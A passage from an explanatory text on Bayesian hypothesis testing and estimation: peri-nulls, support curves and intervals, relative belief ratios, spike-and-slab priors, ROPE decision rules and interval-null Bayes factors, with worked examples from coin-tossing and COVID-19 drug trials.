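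The limit is also a problem for Tukey's claim that all effects differ in some decimal place. If an effect is exactly zero, no experiment could rule out every tiny difference, so nobody could refute the claim. Enough data would reveal any fixed nonzero effect, so the exact null can at least be refuted if it is false.

### Nearly zero instead of exactly zero

Many defenders treat the exact null as a convenient stand-in for "nearly zero". Tukey called the more realistic version, a narrow distribution centred on zero, the "peri-null". The two give almost the same answer in studies of ordinary size. For example, Emily Balcetis and David Dunning asked 90 people to estimate their distance from a bottle of water. The 47 who had just eaten pretzels estimated 25.1 inches on average, and the 43 who had drunk their fill estimated 28.0 inches (t = 2.00, p = .049). With the default Cauchy prior of scale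 0.707, the data favour an effect over exactly zero by 1.259 to 1 (BF01 = 0.79). If the null is instead a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, they favour an effect by 1.167 to 1 (BF01 = 0.86), and both results are too weak to decide between the hypotheses.

The change is still small when the evidence is stronger. If t had been 4.00, the odds in favour of an effect would have been 174 to 1 compared with exactly zero and 124 to 1 compared with the peri-null. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of an effect would be 0.994 and 0.992, respectively.

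In large samples the two versions separate, and a theorem describes where the peri-null ends up. As the sample grows without limit, BF01 converges to

(density of the peri-null prior at the true effect) ÷ (density of the alternative's prior at the true effect).

Both hypotheses use the same likelihood, and with enough data it is a very narrow spike at the true effect. Each hypothesis's average likelihood is then the area of the spike multiplied by its prior density at that point. The area cancels from the Bayes factor, leaving the ratio of the two prior densities. More data make the spike narrower but do not change this ratio.

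At zero, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01 has a density of 39.9 and the default Cauchy prior has a density of 0.450. The evidence for "nearly zero" can therefore never exceed about 89 to 1, however large the sample. The table shows BF01 against the same Cauchy alternative for measurements with a known variance of 1 and a sample mean of exactly zero.

| Observations | Exactly zero | Peri-null, width 0.01 | Peri-null, width 0.05 |
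|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 63 | 17.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 886 | 88 | 17.7 |
| no limit | infinite | 89 | 17.7 |

The evidence against a peri-null also has a limit, however large the sample. With a width of 0.05, the odds approach about 156 to 1 against the peri-null if the true effect is 0.2. If the true effect is 0.1, they approach about 2.4 to 1 in its favour, because the peri-null prior is still denser at 0.1 than the Cauchy prior.

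The Bayes factor for a peri-null is therefore inconsistent, unlike the one for an exact null. This is a serious loss for anyone who shares Jeffreys's aim of attaching probabilities near 1 to a law. But the limit is reasonable for a sceptic who believes that the effect is small and probably not zero. If the true effect is 0.001, both the sceptic and the proponent of the Cauchy prior allowed for it, so neither is wrong. The Bayes factor of 89 to 1 measures how much more probability the sceptic had put near the true effect.

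Some changes to the null restore part of the consistency. An analyst can split the null's probability between exactly zero and a narrow distribution around zero, the peri-null. Evidence for this mixture then grows without limit if the effect is exactly zero, and a tiny real effect no longer guarantees rejection. Alternatively, the analyst can make the peri-null narrower as the sample grows, but then the prior depends on the planned sample size, and the same data can give different answers when analysed all at once or in batches.

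Kelter recommends the opposite of Wagenmakers and gives up on exact nulls for most research. His paper defends the Full Bayesian Significance Test, which measures evidence against a null by the posterior probability of the values the data support more than the null. The test uses a smooth prior, so it can reject an exact null but never confirm one. Kelter considers this appropriate because he thinks an exact null is rarely true outside general laws. He grants that his approach begs the question by giving the null no probability, and says that Bayes factors beg it the other way. He argues that researchers should choose between the approaches based on their prior beliefs, not on a wish to be able to confirm a null.

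He makes an exception for real laws, such as "all swans are white". Replacing that law with "between 95% and 100% of swans are white" would change its meaning. For a clinical trial, he recommends testing a range of effects around zero, because an exact null is acceptable there only if it closely approximates the range.

Kelter judges the approximation by a criterion from the statistician James Berger, which allows the likelihood to vary by no more than 5% across the range. With 50 observations and a z of 1.96, only effects within 0.0017 standard deviations of zero meet it, and Kelter concludes that the exact null is already untrustworthy at that sample size. The criterion is too strict for judging a Bayes factor. Spreading the null evenly from −0.05 to 0.05, a range about thirty times as wide, raises BF01 by only about 6%, because the better fit on one side of zero slightly outweighs the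 worse fit on the other. With 5,000 observations and the same z, the same change multiplies BF01 by about 2.3. Kelter's warning is right for samples of that size, where a researcher who tests exactly zero needs a reason to believe the effect is exactly zero.

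## The evidence for every value of the parameter

Testing a rate of exactly 0.5 requires a reason to single out that value. A researcher without one can compute a Bayes factor for every rate, treating 0.49, 0.53 and all the others as the null in turn. The alternative stays the same throughout, here the uniform prior on rates from 0 to 1. Plotting these Bayes factors against the rate gives a support curve, whose height at 0.5 is the BF01 of 3.344.

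### From one Bayes factor to a curve

Nobody needs to work out each Bayes factor separately. Bayes' rule for a single value of the parameter is

posterior density of θ = prior density of θ × (likelihood of θ ÷ marginal likelihood),

where both densities belong to the alternative, with no lump of probability on any value. Dividing by the prior density gives a quantity called the evidence ratio:

evidence ratio of θ = posterior density ÷ prior density = likelihood of θ ÷ marginal likelihood.

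At the null value, the likelihood is the probability of the data under the null, and the marginal likelihood is their probability under the alternative, so the evidence ratio is BF01. Statisticians call this the Savage–Dickey result, after Leonard Savage and James Dickey.

In the running example, the uniform prior has a density of 1 everywhere, so the evidence ratio equals the posterior density, which is 3.344 at a rate of 0.5.

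The result needs an extra condition when a model has other unknowns, such as the measurement variance. Their prior under the null must be the same as their prior under the alternative when θ equals the null value. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, regard violating this condition as a contradiction in the analyst's beliefs.

For the 985 trials, the support curve rises from 0.12 at a rate of 0.48 to 3.3 at 0.5, and peaks at about 25 at the observed rate of 0.532, the best-supported value. It then falls to 13 at 0.55, 3.3 at 0.564 and 0.002 at 0.6. Dividing the height at one rate by the height at another gives the Bayes factor between them. The curve shows both halves of a Lindley case, because the support for 0.5 is above 1 but 7.5 times lower than the support at the peak. The rate 0.564 has the same support as 0.5, and some statisticians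 call such a value the "counternull". A researcher who reports support for 0.5 should be ready to report that 0.564 has just as much.

A horizontal cut through the curve gives a support interval, which contains every value whose evidence ratio reaches the chosen level.

| Evidence ratio of at least | Rates | Posterior probability of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.479 to 0.584 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.492 to 0.572 | 0.989 |
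| 3 | 0.499 to 0.565 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.510 to 0.554 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.521 to 0.543 | 0.50 |

The interval at level 3 only just includes 0.5, and the interval at level 10 excludes it. A higher level requires more evidence for each value in the interval, but it makes the interval narrower and so less likely to contain the true rate. Above a level of about 25, the interval is empty.

### Support intervals, support curves and relative belief

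Wagenmakers and colleagues proposed the support interval so that an interval and a Bayes factor from the same data would agree. The usual 95% credible interval for the 985 trials runs from 0.501 to 0.563 and excludes 0.5, although BF01 favours 0.5. The support interval at level 1 contains exactly the values that the Bayes factor favours over the alternative, so it includes 0.5 whenever BF01 favours 0.5.

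Pawel (2025), in *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, turns the support interval into a complete method of estimation. He recommends reporting the best-supported value, which he calls the maximum evidence estimate, together with the curve's height there and a support interval. He also allows the alternative to change with the value being tested, as it does in default Bayes factors, whose priors are centred on the null. The resulting curve doesn't come from a single prior and posterior, so its heights are still Bayes factors but no longer evidence ratios.

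Pawel also points out a link to confidence intervals. Because of the limit on misleading evidence against a true null, the support interval at level 1/20 contains the true value in at least 95% of studies. But it is wider than the ordinary 95% confidence interval. For the 985 trials it runs from 0.476 to 0.588, which is nearly twice as wide.

Evans had been working on the same ratio since the 1990s under the name "relative belief ratio". He starts from the principle, also held by philosophers of science such as Karl Popper, that data are evidence for a claim if they raise its probability and against it if they lower it. This makes 1 the only natural place to cut the curve. Evans calls the parameter values with a ratio above 1 the plausible region and reports the region's posterior probability, 0.989 here, as a measure of how far to trust the estimate. He had earlier used a region with a fixed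 posterior probability, such as 95%, but it could include values that the data had made less credible.

When one fixed prior describes the alternative, Pawel's maximum evidence estimate and Evans's relative belief estimate are the same number, and the plausible region is the support interval at level 1. The disagreement is over whether to put a lump of probability on the null. Al-Labadi and his co-authors object to changing a good prior just to make a test possible. With the lump, their relative belief ratio also no longer equals the Bayes factor. If θ = 0.5 starts with a probability of one half, the 985 trials raise that probability to 0.77. The relative belief ratio is then only 1.54, while BF01 is still 3.344.

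Followers of Royall form an interval from the values where the same curve is at least a set fraction of its peak, such as one eighth, so they need no prior. In the running example, this interval runs from just below 0.5 to 0.564. But the method has no natural dividing line between evidence for a value and evidence against it, and Pawel objects that it compares every value with the alternative that fits the data best.

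None of these regions leaves out a value that predicted the data better than one it includes, but some confidence intervals do. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, criticise a method that the physicists Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins designed for quantities that cannot be negative. For a measurement of 1.70 with a standard error of 1, its 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 3.66. The interval leaves out 0.05 and includes 3.6, although 0.05 is closer to the measurement and made that measurement more probable. Evans and Zheng accept that such intervals have their stated error rates. They want researchers to use error rates to design studies and evidence to interpret them.

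### How strong is the evidence for one half?

Evans uses the height of the curve only to tell whether the evidence is for or against a value. Al-Labadi and colleagues defend this with a criminal case. Suppose a culprit left a trace that 1,000 people in a population of a million would match, and the police pick one of the matching people at random. The suspect's probability of guilt has risen from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, so the suspect is almost certainly innocent. But the Bayes factor for guilt is about 1,000, which is "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale.

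For a yes-or-no question like this one, the posterior probability measures the strength of the evidence. A single value of a continuous parameter has zero posterior probability, so Evans uses the combined posterior probability of all values with no more evidence than the null. This is the 0.045 from the earlier discussion of Lindley cases. The true rate has probability 0.955 of being a value that gained more credibility than 0.5 did, so the evidence for an even chance is positive but weak.

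Evidence against a value needs no such check. Wherever the evidence ratio is at most r, the posterior density is at most r times the prior density, so the combined posterior probability of all such values is at most r. A tiny evidence ratio at the null therefore always comes with a tiny strength, which Evans counts as strong evidence against the null. A large ratio at the null does not guarantee a large strength.

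The strength for an exact value has a drawback. With a wide prior it is almost the same number as the two-sided p-value, so when the null is true, more data do not push it towards 1. An example in Evans shows this. He simulates data from a normal distribution whose mean has a true size of 2. With two observations, the evidence ratio at 2 is 1.41 and the strength is 0.42. With more data, the ratio rises to 5.00 but the strength only to 0.44. (The article gives the larger sample as 10, but its own formulas yield these figures at 20.)

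His remedy is to decide in advance what difference matters and divide the parameter into steps of that size. The strength for the step containing the true value then approaches 1 as the sample grows. If a difference of 0.02 matters in the running example, the step from 0.49 to 0.51 has an evidence ratio of 3.98, as we saw when shrinking an interval around one half. The steps from 0.51 to 0.53 and from 0.53 to 0.55 have ratios of about 18 and 21. The strength for 0.49 to 0.51 is about 0.09, so the evidence is still weak, but a larger study could now make it strong.

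### One drug trial, several alternatives

Pawel's main illustration of how the alternative affects the curve is the RECOVERY trial, a large British study of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19. One part of the trial compared the anti-inflammatory drug baricitinib with usual care and estimated a log hazard ratio of −0.14, with a standard error of 0.064. The hazard ratio compares the death rates in the two groups, and its logarithm is 0 when the drug makes no difference. The estimate corresponds to a death rate about 13% lower with the drug, and the p-value for no effect is about 0.03.

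Pawel tries several normal priors for the alternative, all with a standard deviation of 0.12. The first is based on eight earlier trials, whose combined estimate was −0.56, which corresponds to a 43% lower death rate. The heights in the table come from applying his formulas to the rounded trial result.

| Centre of the alternative's prior | Support interval at level 1 | Height at −0.14 | BF01 for no effect |
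|---|---|---|---|
| −0.56, from earlier trials | −0.35 to 0.08 | about 250 | about 23 |
| −0.14, the observed result | −0.22 to −0.06 | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| whichever value is under test | −0.23 to −0.05 | 2.1 | 0.33 |

The 23 in the top row arises because the earlier trials predicted a far larger benefit than RECOVERY found, so nearly any modest effect beats that prediction, including no effect and even slight harm. On its own, the 23 would look like strong evidence that baricitinib does nothing, but the curve is 11 times as high at the observed −0.14 as at zero. The ratio is also 11 in the middle row, because both curves are the same likelihoods divided by different constants. In the bottom row the ratio is only 6.4, but this is not a Bayes factor between the two values, because each is compared with a different alternative.

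The best-supported value in every row is −0.14, the observed estimate. This always happens in the normal model with priors of these kinds. A fixed alternative only rescales the likelihood, which peaks at the estimate, and an alternative that moves with the tested value leaves the curve symmetrical around the same point. The curve's only new information is therefore its height at each value, which needs careful interpretation. When the prior centres on the tested value, the height at the peak equals the maximum evidence for a true null from the earlier discussion of sample size, whatever the trial found.

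A badly chosen alternative can leave the curve without a peak. Pawel also tests each value against one that is larger by a fixed amount. With a gap of 0.1, the Bayes factor favours a log hazard ratio of 1 over 1.1 by about 4 trillion to 1, although a log hazard ratio of 1 would mean that the drug nearly triples the death rate. The Bayes factors for larger values are even higher, and the support interval at level 1 starts at −0.19 and has no upper end. Each comparison is correct, but the data can strongly favour one value over a slightly larger one even when both are absurd.

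Very wide priors cause a different problem. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (Pawel, Ly and Wagenmakers, 2023) shows that as the prior widens without limit, the support interval at level 1 grows to include every possible value, whatever the data. This is the curve's version of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The interval grows slowly, though, and its ends are much less sensitive to the prior than the heights of the curve are. If the baricitinib prior, centred on the result, had a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 0.12, the peak would rise from 2.1 to about 15,600, but the interval would widen only to between −0.42 and 0.14.

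Pawel and colleagues give formulas that need only an estimate and its standard error, so readers can calculate support intervals from published results. For dexamethasone, a steroid in the same trial, the log hazard ratio was −0.19 with a standard error of 0.05. Against an alternative with a standard deviation of 2, the interval at level 10 runs from −0.27 to −0.10, and the interval at level 1/10 runs from −0.37 to 0. The data strongly support every effect in the first interval over that alternative. Zero, which means no effect, is at the edge of the second interval, so the evidence against it is almost strong.

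They also compare types of prior. A prior that moves with the tested value gives nearly the narrowest intervals at ordinary sample sizes and doesn't require a guess at the effect. A non-local prior produces higher peaks but wider intervals, and in a small study it may be the only type that reaches level 10 anywhere.

### Change in belief, not belief

The support curve shows how much the data have changed the credibility of each value, but not how credible the value now is, because that also depends on how credible it was before. In the baricitinib example, the eight earlier trials affect the height of the curve but do not pull the best-supported value towards −0.56. Someone who trusted those trials would combine them with the new result and get an estimate of about −0.23.

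Leaving the prior out can be an advantage when researchers want to check an earlier study. Pawel reanalyses an attempt at 17 sites to repeat an experiment in which people found cartoons funnier while smiling. The original difference was 0.82 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.444, and he uses that result as the alternative hypothesis. At the site with the most negative result, the support curve peaks at the site's own estimate of −0.58, while the posterior peaks at 0.09 because it is pulled towards the original result. For all sites together, the best-supported difference is 0.03, and the Bayes factor for a difference of zero against the original finding is 29. A difference of about 0.06 has the same Bayes factor, so the 29 is evidence that the original effect was much too large but is little help in judging whether the true effect is exactly zero.

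The curve can also show that a hypothesis favoured by the Bayes factor fits the data poorly. A physical model of coin tossing predicts that a coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time. František Bartoš and colleagues had 48 people toss coins 350,757 times, and the coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. These data favour an alternative concentrated around 0.51 over exactly one half by about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 1. But the support interval at level 1 runs from 0.506 to 0.509, which excludes 0.51 itself, and the data favour that alternative, which also covers nearby values, over exactly 0.51 by about 6 to 1.

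The cause was the analysis's assumption that all the tosses had the same probability, although the results differed from person to person. When Pawel lets the probability vary between people, the best-supported values are 0.51 for the average and 0.016 for the standard deviation between people. The support for that average is modest, with a height of 2.2, because 48 people provide less information about people in general than 350,757 independent tosses would. A support curve shows the evidence for every value of the parameter, but only within one model.

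### Varying the alternative instead of the null

In *Bayes factor functions for reporting outcomes of hypothesis tests* (2022), Valen Johnson, Sandipan Pramanik and Rachael Shudde proposed a similar-looking curve for a different question. They keep the null at zero and plot the Bayes factor against the effect size expected under the alternative, much as Gallistel plots it against the upper limit of his alternative. They calculate the Bayes factor from ordinary test statistics, which makes it easy to combine results from several studies.

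Datta and colleagues consider 100 observations with z = 1, which puts the sample mean at 0.1 standard deviations. Their alternative is a non-local prior with two humps, and they plot the Bayes factor against the location of the peaks. The data favour zero by more than about 2.7 to 1 when the peaks are beyond ±0.12, by more than 20 to 1 beyond ±0.32, and by more than 148 to 1 beyond ±0.50. As the peaks move towards zero, the Bayes factor approaches 1 but never favours the alternative.

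A support curve for the same data, with a normal prior of scale τ = 1 centred on zero as the alternative, has a height of 6.1 at zero, 10.1 at 0.1, 6.1 at 0.2, 1.4 at 0.3 and 0.003 at 0.5. The Bayes factor function is more useful for choosing between zero and a theory that predicts effects of about half a standard deviation. But a reader who saw only that function might think zero was the best value, since no alternative on the plot beats it. The support curve shows that 0.1 fits better than zero, although only by 1.65 to 1, and that 0.2 fits as well as zero. Pawel notes that the two curves can coincide if the alternative is a single value and the hypotheses swap roles, but that neither method would naturally be used that way.

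### A supported value next to a rejected one

In *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?*, Smithson finds another problem with cutting the curve at fixed levels. He counts a value as supported if its evidence ratio is at least 3 and as rejected if it is at most 1/3. With a uniform prior and a success rate of 0.5156 in 6,193 trials, the evidence ratio is 3.1 at 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.495, so the analyst accepts 0.5 but rejects a rate only half a percentage point lower.

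With enough data, the two values can be arbitrarily close together. For a normal mean, suppose that zero has an evidence ratio of 3 and the sample mean is positive. With 5,000 observations, the nearest rejected value below zero is about −0.011. With 500,000, it is about −0.0009. The support curve becomes steeper as the sample grows, so it falls from 3 to 1/3 over a shorter distance.

Much of the quandary Smithson describes comes from the labels "supported" and "rejected", which suggest two separate categories, although the evidence ratio changes smoothly from one rate to the next. The 6,193 trials favour the "supported" rate of 0.5 over the "rejected" 0.495 by about 9.4 to 1, and a large sample ought to distinguish neighbouring rates. The labels also hide a larger difference between 0.5 and the best-supported rate, 0.5156, which has an evidence ratio of about 63 and is favoured over 0.5 by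 20 to 1.

The example does count against accepting 0.5 as a stand-in for "about one half". If half a percentage point is too little to matter, that conclusion should also cover 0.495, and the evidence ratio at a single point is the wrong quantity to report. The researcher needs to know how much probability lies within the range of rates close enough to one half.

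## Posterior summaries and what "best bet" means

Smithson's *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* recommends comparing values along the support curve to find the "best bet" on a parameter, and describes evidence ratios and Bayes factors as betting odds. But the fair odds on a claim depend on its probability, which depends on the prior as well as the data.

Under the uniform prior, a ticket that pays $1 if the true success rate lies between 0.49 and 0.51 has a fair price of 2 cents. After 524 successes in 985 trials, the range has a posterior probability of 0.08, which raises the fair price to 8 cents. The evidence ratio of the range, 3.98, is the new price divided by the old one. A buyer who saw the data and could still pay the old price would expect to get back about $4 for every dollar, even though the ticket has a 92% chance of losing. A ticket on a tiny range around 0.532,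 bought at its old price, would return about $25 per dollar on average. The best-supported value is therefore the best bet against a bookmaker who hasn't seen the data. Once the prices take the data into account, every ticket has the same expected return per dollar.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the rate is exactly 0.5. After the trials, its fair price is 77 cents for someone who gave that rate a prior probability of one half, 27 cents for someone who gave it one tenth, and nothing for someone with a uniform prior, although all three agree that BF01 is 3.344. The fair odds between two exact rates also depend on the prior. The data are 7.5 times as probable under a rate of 0.532 as under 0.5, but odds of 7.5 to 1 on 0.532 are fair only for someone who thought the two rates equally probable beforehand. Someone who had thought 0.5 a hundred times as probable as 0.532 should still give odds of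 13 to 1 on 0.5.

### The best single guess

A researcher who has to report one number needs to decide how heavily to penalise different errors, and statisticians call this penalty a loss function. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best guess is the posterior mean. If it grows in proportion to the error, the best guess is the median. Raising a guess slightly increases the error whenever the truth is at or below it, so doing so reduces the expected penalty only while more than half of the probability lies above the guess. If every error is equally bad, however small, the best guess is the mode, the most probable value.

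The choice of penalty makes no practical difference in the running example with the uniform prior, but it matters with a spike-and-slab prior that puts half its weight on exactly 0.5.

| Posterior summary | Uniform prior | Half the prior on exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.532 | 0.507 |
| Median | 0.532 | 0.500 |
| Mode | 0.532 | 0.500 (probability 0.77) |
| 95% credible interval | 0.501 to 0.563 | 0.500 to about 0.55 |

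The posterior mean of 0.507 averages a 77% chance that the rate is exactly 0.5 with a 23% chance that it is near 0.532. Hardly anyone would believe that the rate is actually close to 0.507, since the posterior probability that it lies between 0.505 and 0.510 is less than 1%. The mean is still the right guess for minimising expected squared error, because it keeps the error modest in both cases.

The right-hand column depends on the weight of the spike. With a tenth of the prior on 0.5 instead of half, the mean is 0.523 and the median 0.524. The credible interval is even more sensitive. It only just excludes 0.5 under the uniform prior, and a prior probability of one in a thousand for exactly 0.5 is enough to bring 0.5 back inside it.

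### Why a test and an interval seem to disagree

Psychologists have long worried that a Bayes factor can favour the null while a credible interval from the same data excludes it. Rouder, Haaf and Vandekerckhove (2018), in *Bayesian inference for psychology, part IV*, trace the conflict to the use of different models. The usual interval comes from a smooth prior, the slab, which treats zero like any other value. The usual Bayes factor compares the slab with a spike at zero. Combining the two in one prior gives a single posterior for both testing and estimation, and the Bayes factor is the factor by which the data change the odds of the spike against the slab.

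The combined prior also changes the estimates. Suppose 40 observations have a known variance of 1, the slab is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the spike at zero starts with a probability of one half. Rouder and colleagues' model then gives these posterior means:

| Observed effect | Estimate from the slab alone | Posterior probability of exactly zero | Estimate with the spike |
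|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | almost 0 | 0.98 |

(The article's printed formula for the probability of the spike has the Bayes factor upside down. The table uses the corrected version.)

The spike pulls small estimates most of the way to zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. Rouder and colleagues call this adaptive shrinkage and value it as protection against overstating modest effects. But it also makes the estimate depend on the width of the slab. For an observed effect of 0.3, raising the slab's variance from 1 to 10 barely moves the estimate under the slab alone, from 0.293 to 0.299, but halves the estimate with the spike, from 0.14 to 0.07. The often-praised advantage of estimation over Bayes factors, that it is less sensitive to the prior, holds only with a smooth prior, which already rules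 out an exact zero.

Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*, explain this kind of conflict in terms of prior odds. Their example is a coin that lands heads 60 times in 100. BF01 is 1.1, slightly in favour of a fair coin, but the 95% credible interval under the uniform prior runs from 0.502 to 0.691, which excludes 0.5. A researcher who concludes from the Bayes factor that the coin is probably fair has assumed even prior odds. Reporting that the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate assumes instead that a fair coin has a prior probability of zero. With even odds throughout, the posterior mean is 0.547, the median is 0.500, and the interval runs from 0.500 to 0.676, so the conflict disappears.

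They simulated a million coins to show that the combined estimates are the right ones to report. Half the coins were exactly fair, the rest had rates drawn from the uniform prior, and each was flipped ten times. Among the 148,022 coins that gave four heads, the true rates averaged 0.474, as the combined posterior predicts. The slab alone predicts 0.417. The slab's 95% interval contained the true rate for only 86% of the coins that gave one head.

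The simulation shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but it can't show that half of real coins, or real effects, come from a spike. Campbell and Gustafson say that the calibration holds only when the prior matches the process that generates the data. If every coin had come from the uniform prior, the slab's estimates would have been the accurate ones. Their advice is still sound for anyone who reports a Bayes factor against an exact null, since they have already treated the null as a real possibility. Someone who gives the exact null no probability can use the slab's interval, but shouldn't present the exclusion of 0.5 as a discovery, because the prior had already excluded it.

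Their research example covers 216 people, 23 of whom had a distress-prone "type D" personality. For body mass index, the estimated difference between the groups was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.45, and BF01 was 4.2. Including the spike at zero, with even prior odds, gives a probability of 0.81 that there is no difference and narrows the interval to between −0.18 and 0.28. For a score of negative feelings, the data favoured a difference by 10²⁰ to 1, and including the spike changed nothing.

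A single toss shows that the two questions remain distinct even with one prior. After one tail, BF01 is 1, so the probability that the coin is fair stays at 0.5. The other half of the probability was evenly divided between rates of heads below and above one half, and is now split 0.375 to 0.125. The toss is therefore evidence that the coin favours tails if it is biased, but not evidence about whether it is biased.

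### A range around the null value

Many researchers care whether an effect is too small to matter, not whether it is exactly zero. For this purpose, the psychologist John Kruschke uses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), a range around the null value within which the researcher decides in advance to treat all values as negligible. In *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*, he compares the ROPE with the highest density interval, the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability. The researcher accepts the null value for practical purposes if the interval lies entirely inside the ROPE, rejects it if the interval lies entirely outside, and stays undecided if the two partly overlap.

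With a uniform prior, the interval for the 985 trials is 0.501 to 0.563. A ROPE of 0.49 to 0.51 overlaps it, so the verdict is "undecided". With 985 trials, no result near one half could have led to acceptance, because the interval is about 0.06 wide and the ROPE is only 0.02. If the trials split exactly evenly, it would take about 9,600 of them for the interval to fit inside the ROPE.

"Undecided" covers very different situations. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, propose reporting the ROPE's posterior probability and accepting the null range when it exceeds 0.95. For the 985 trials, the range 0.44 to 0.56 has a posterior probability of 0.96, so their rule accepts it. Kruschke's rule doesn't, because the interval extends to 0.563.

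Another advantage of their version is that it doesn't depend on the scale of measurement, as the highest density interval does. That dependence is one reason to take seriously the charge in the title of *The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent*. Suppose a study compares two risks, and the logarithm of their ratio has a normal posterior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.35. The researcher regards any ratio between one half and two as negligible. On the logarithmic scale, the 95% highest density interval corresponds to ratios from 0.504 to 1.99, so the researcher accepts the null range. On the scale of the ratio itself, the interval runs from 0.43 to 1.83, which extends below one half, so the researcher is undecided. The posterior probability that the ratio is between one half and two is 0.952 on either scale.

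### Testing the range with a Bayes factor

A Bayes factor can also take the whole range as its null hypothesis. This interval-null Bayes factor is the posterior odds on the range divided by its prior odds. In the running example, the uniform prior gives the range 0.49 to 0.51 a probability of 0.02 and the posterior gives it 0.0796, so

BF01 = (0.0796 ÷ 0.9204) ÷ (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 4.2.

The bookmaker's 3.98 compares the range with the whole uniform prior, including the range itself, while the 4.2 compares it only with the rates outside. The data favour "about one half" by 4.2 to 1, but its posterior probability is only 8% because the uniform prior started with odds of 49 to 1 against it. A researcher who starts with even odds gets a posterior probability of 81%.

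| Range treated as negligible | Posterior probability, uniform prior | BF01 for the range | Posterior probability, even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.08 | 4.2 | 0.81 |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.23 | 7.0 | 0.88 |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.45 | 12.9 | 0.93 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.87 | 62 | 0.98 |

Campbell and Gustafson find the same pattern in their example of 60 heads in 100 tosses. The data favour a rate between 0.45 and 0.55 by 1.7 to 1, but under the uniform prior that range has a posterior probability of 0.16. So replacing the exact null with a range does not remove the disagreement between tests and estimates, because the prior odds cause it in both cases.

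Liao and colleagues use this relation to explain why ROPE results look more robust than Bayes factors. Suppose 100 observations have a mean of 0.15, the ROPE runs from −0.1 to 0.1, and the prior is normal. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 raises the interval-null BF01 from 5.1 to 54, but the posterior probability of the ROPE only falls from 0.307 to 0.302. The wider prior raises the Bayes factor, as it does with an exact null, but it also cuts the ROPE's prior probability to about a tenth of its former value, so the two changes nearly cancel. They don't cancel for someone who keeps the prior odds even, who would be 84% sure that the effect is negligible with the narrower prior and 98% sure with the wider one.

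In a 2019 post on Bayesian Spectacles, Wagenmakers objects that intervals, equivalence tests and the ROPE all start by assuming that the point null is false. He asks how much 52 successes in 100 trials should raise our confidence in a rate of exactly one half, and says that these methods can't be used to answer this. BF01 against the uniform alternative is 7.4. He is right that Kruschke's rule produces no such number and that a smooth prior can't express confidence in an exact value. But the probability of the range 0.49 to 0.51 rises from 0.02 before the 100 trials to 0.149 after them, also a factor of 7.4. A researcher can therefore measure the evidence for "about one half" by reporting the probability of the range before and after the data.

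### Smithson's combined rule

To address the problems with exact nulls, Smithson combines the ROPE with the support interval. The researcher chooses a ROPE and an evidence threshold before collecting the data, and accepts the null if the support interval contains the null value and lies entirely inside the ROPE. In his example, 5,000 observations have a mean of 0.0356, and the threshold is 3. The support interval runs from 0 to 0.071, which fits inside a ROPE of −0.1 to 0.1, so he accepts the null.

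The conclusion is reasonable if "the null" means a negligible effect. Under his vague alternative, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% credible interval runs from 0.008 to 0.063, and the probability of an effect outside the ROPE is about 3 in a million. Kruschke's rule leads to the same conclusion. As the Lindley case showed, the data do not support exactly zero over neighbouring values, and the rule does not change that. With a ROPE of −0.05 to 0.05, the support interval would extend beyond the ROPE and the researcher would have to suspend judgement.

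One problem with the rule is that it requires the support interval to contain zero, which ties a claim about negligible effects back to an exact value. Suppose the sample mean is 0.02. With 5,000 observations, the support interval at level 3 runs from −0.016 to 0.056, so the researcher accepts the null. With 100,000 observations and the same mean, the interval runs from 0.010 to 0.030. The researcher now knows far more precisely that the effect is negligible, but can no longer accept the null under the rule because the interval excludes zero.

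A stricter evidence threshold can also make acceptance easier, because a higher threshold gives a narrower support interval. With 5,000 observations, a mean of 0.01 and a ROPE of −0.04 to 0.04, the upper end of the interval is 0.046 at level 3, so the rule is undecided. At level 10 the upper end is 0.038, and the rule accepts the null. Smithson mentions that a cautious researcher could also require a minimum average evidence ratio inside the ROPE. That average cannot exceed 1 divided by the prior probability of the ROPE, or about 12.6 for a ROPE of −0.1 to 0.1, so the condition depends on the size of the ROPE as well as the evidence. The posterior probability of the ROPE avoids these difficulties.

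### How often the methods go wrong

Statisticians who don't use priors have tested for negligible effects since the 1950s, a practice called equivalence testing. In the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as some margin, instead of no effect. The researcher tries to reject both "too high" and "too low" at the 5% level, which is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. For the 985 trials that interval is 0.506 to 0.558, so the test can't establish that the rate is between 0.49 and 0.51.

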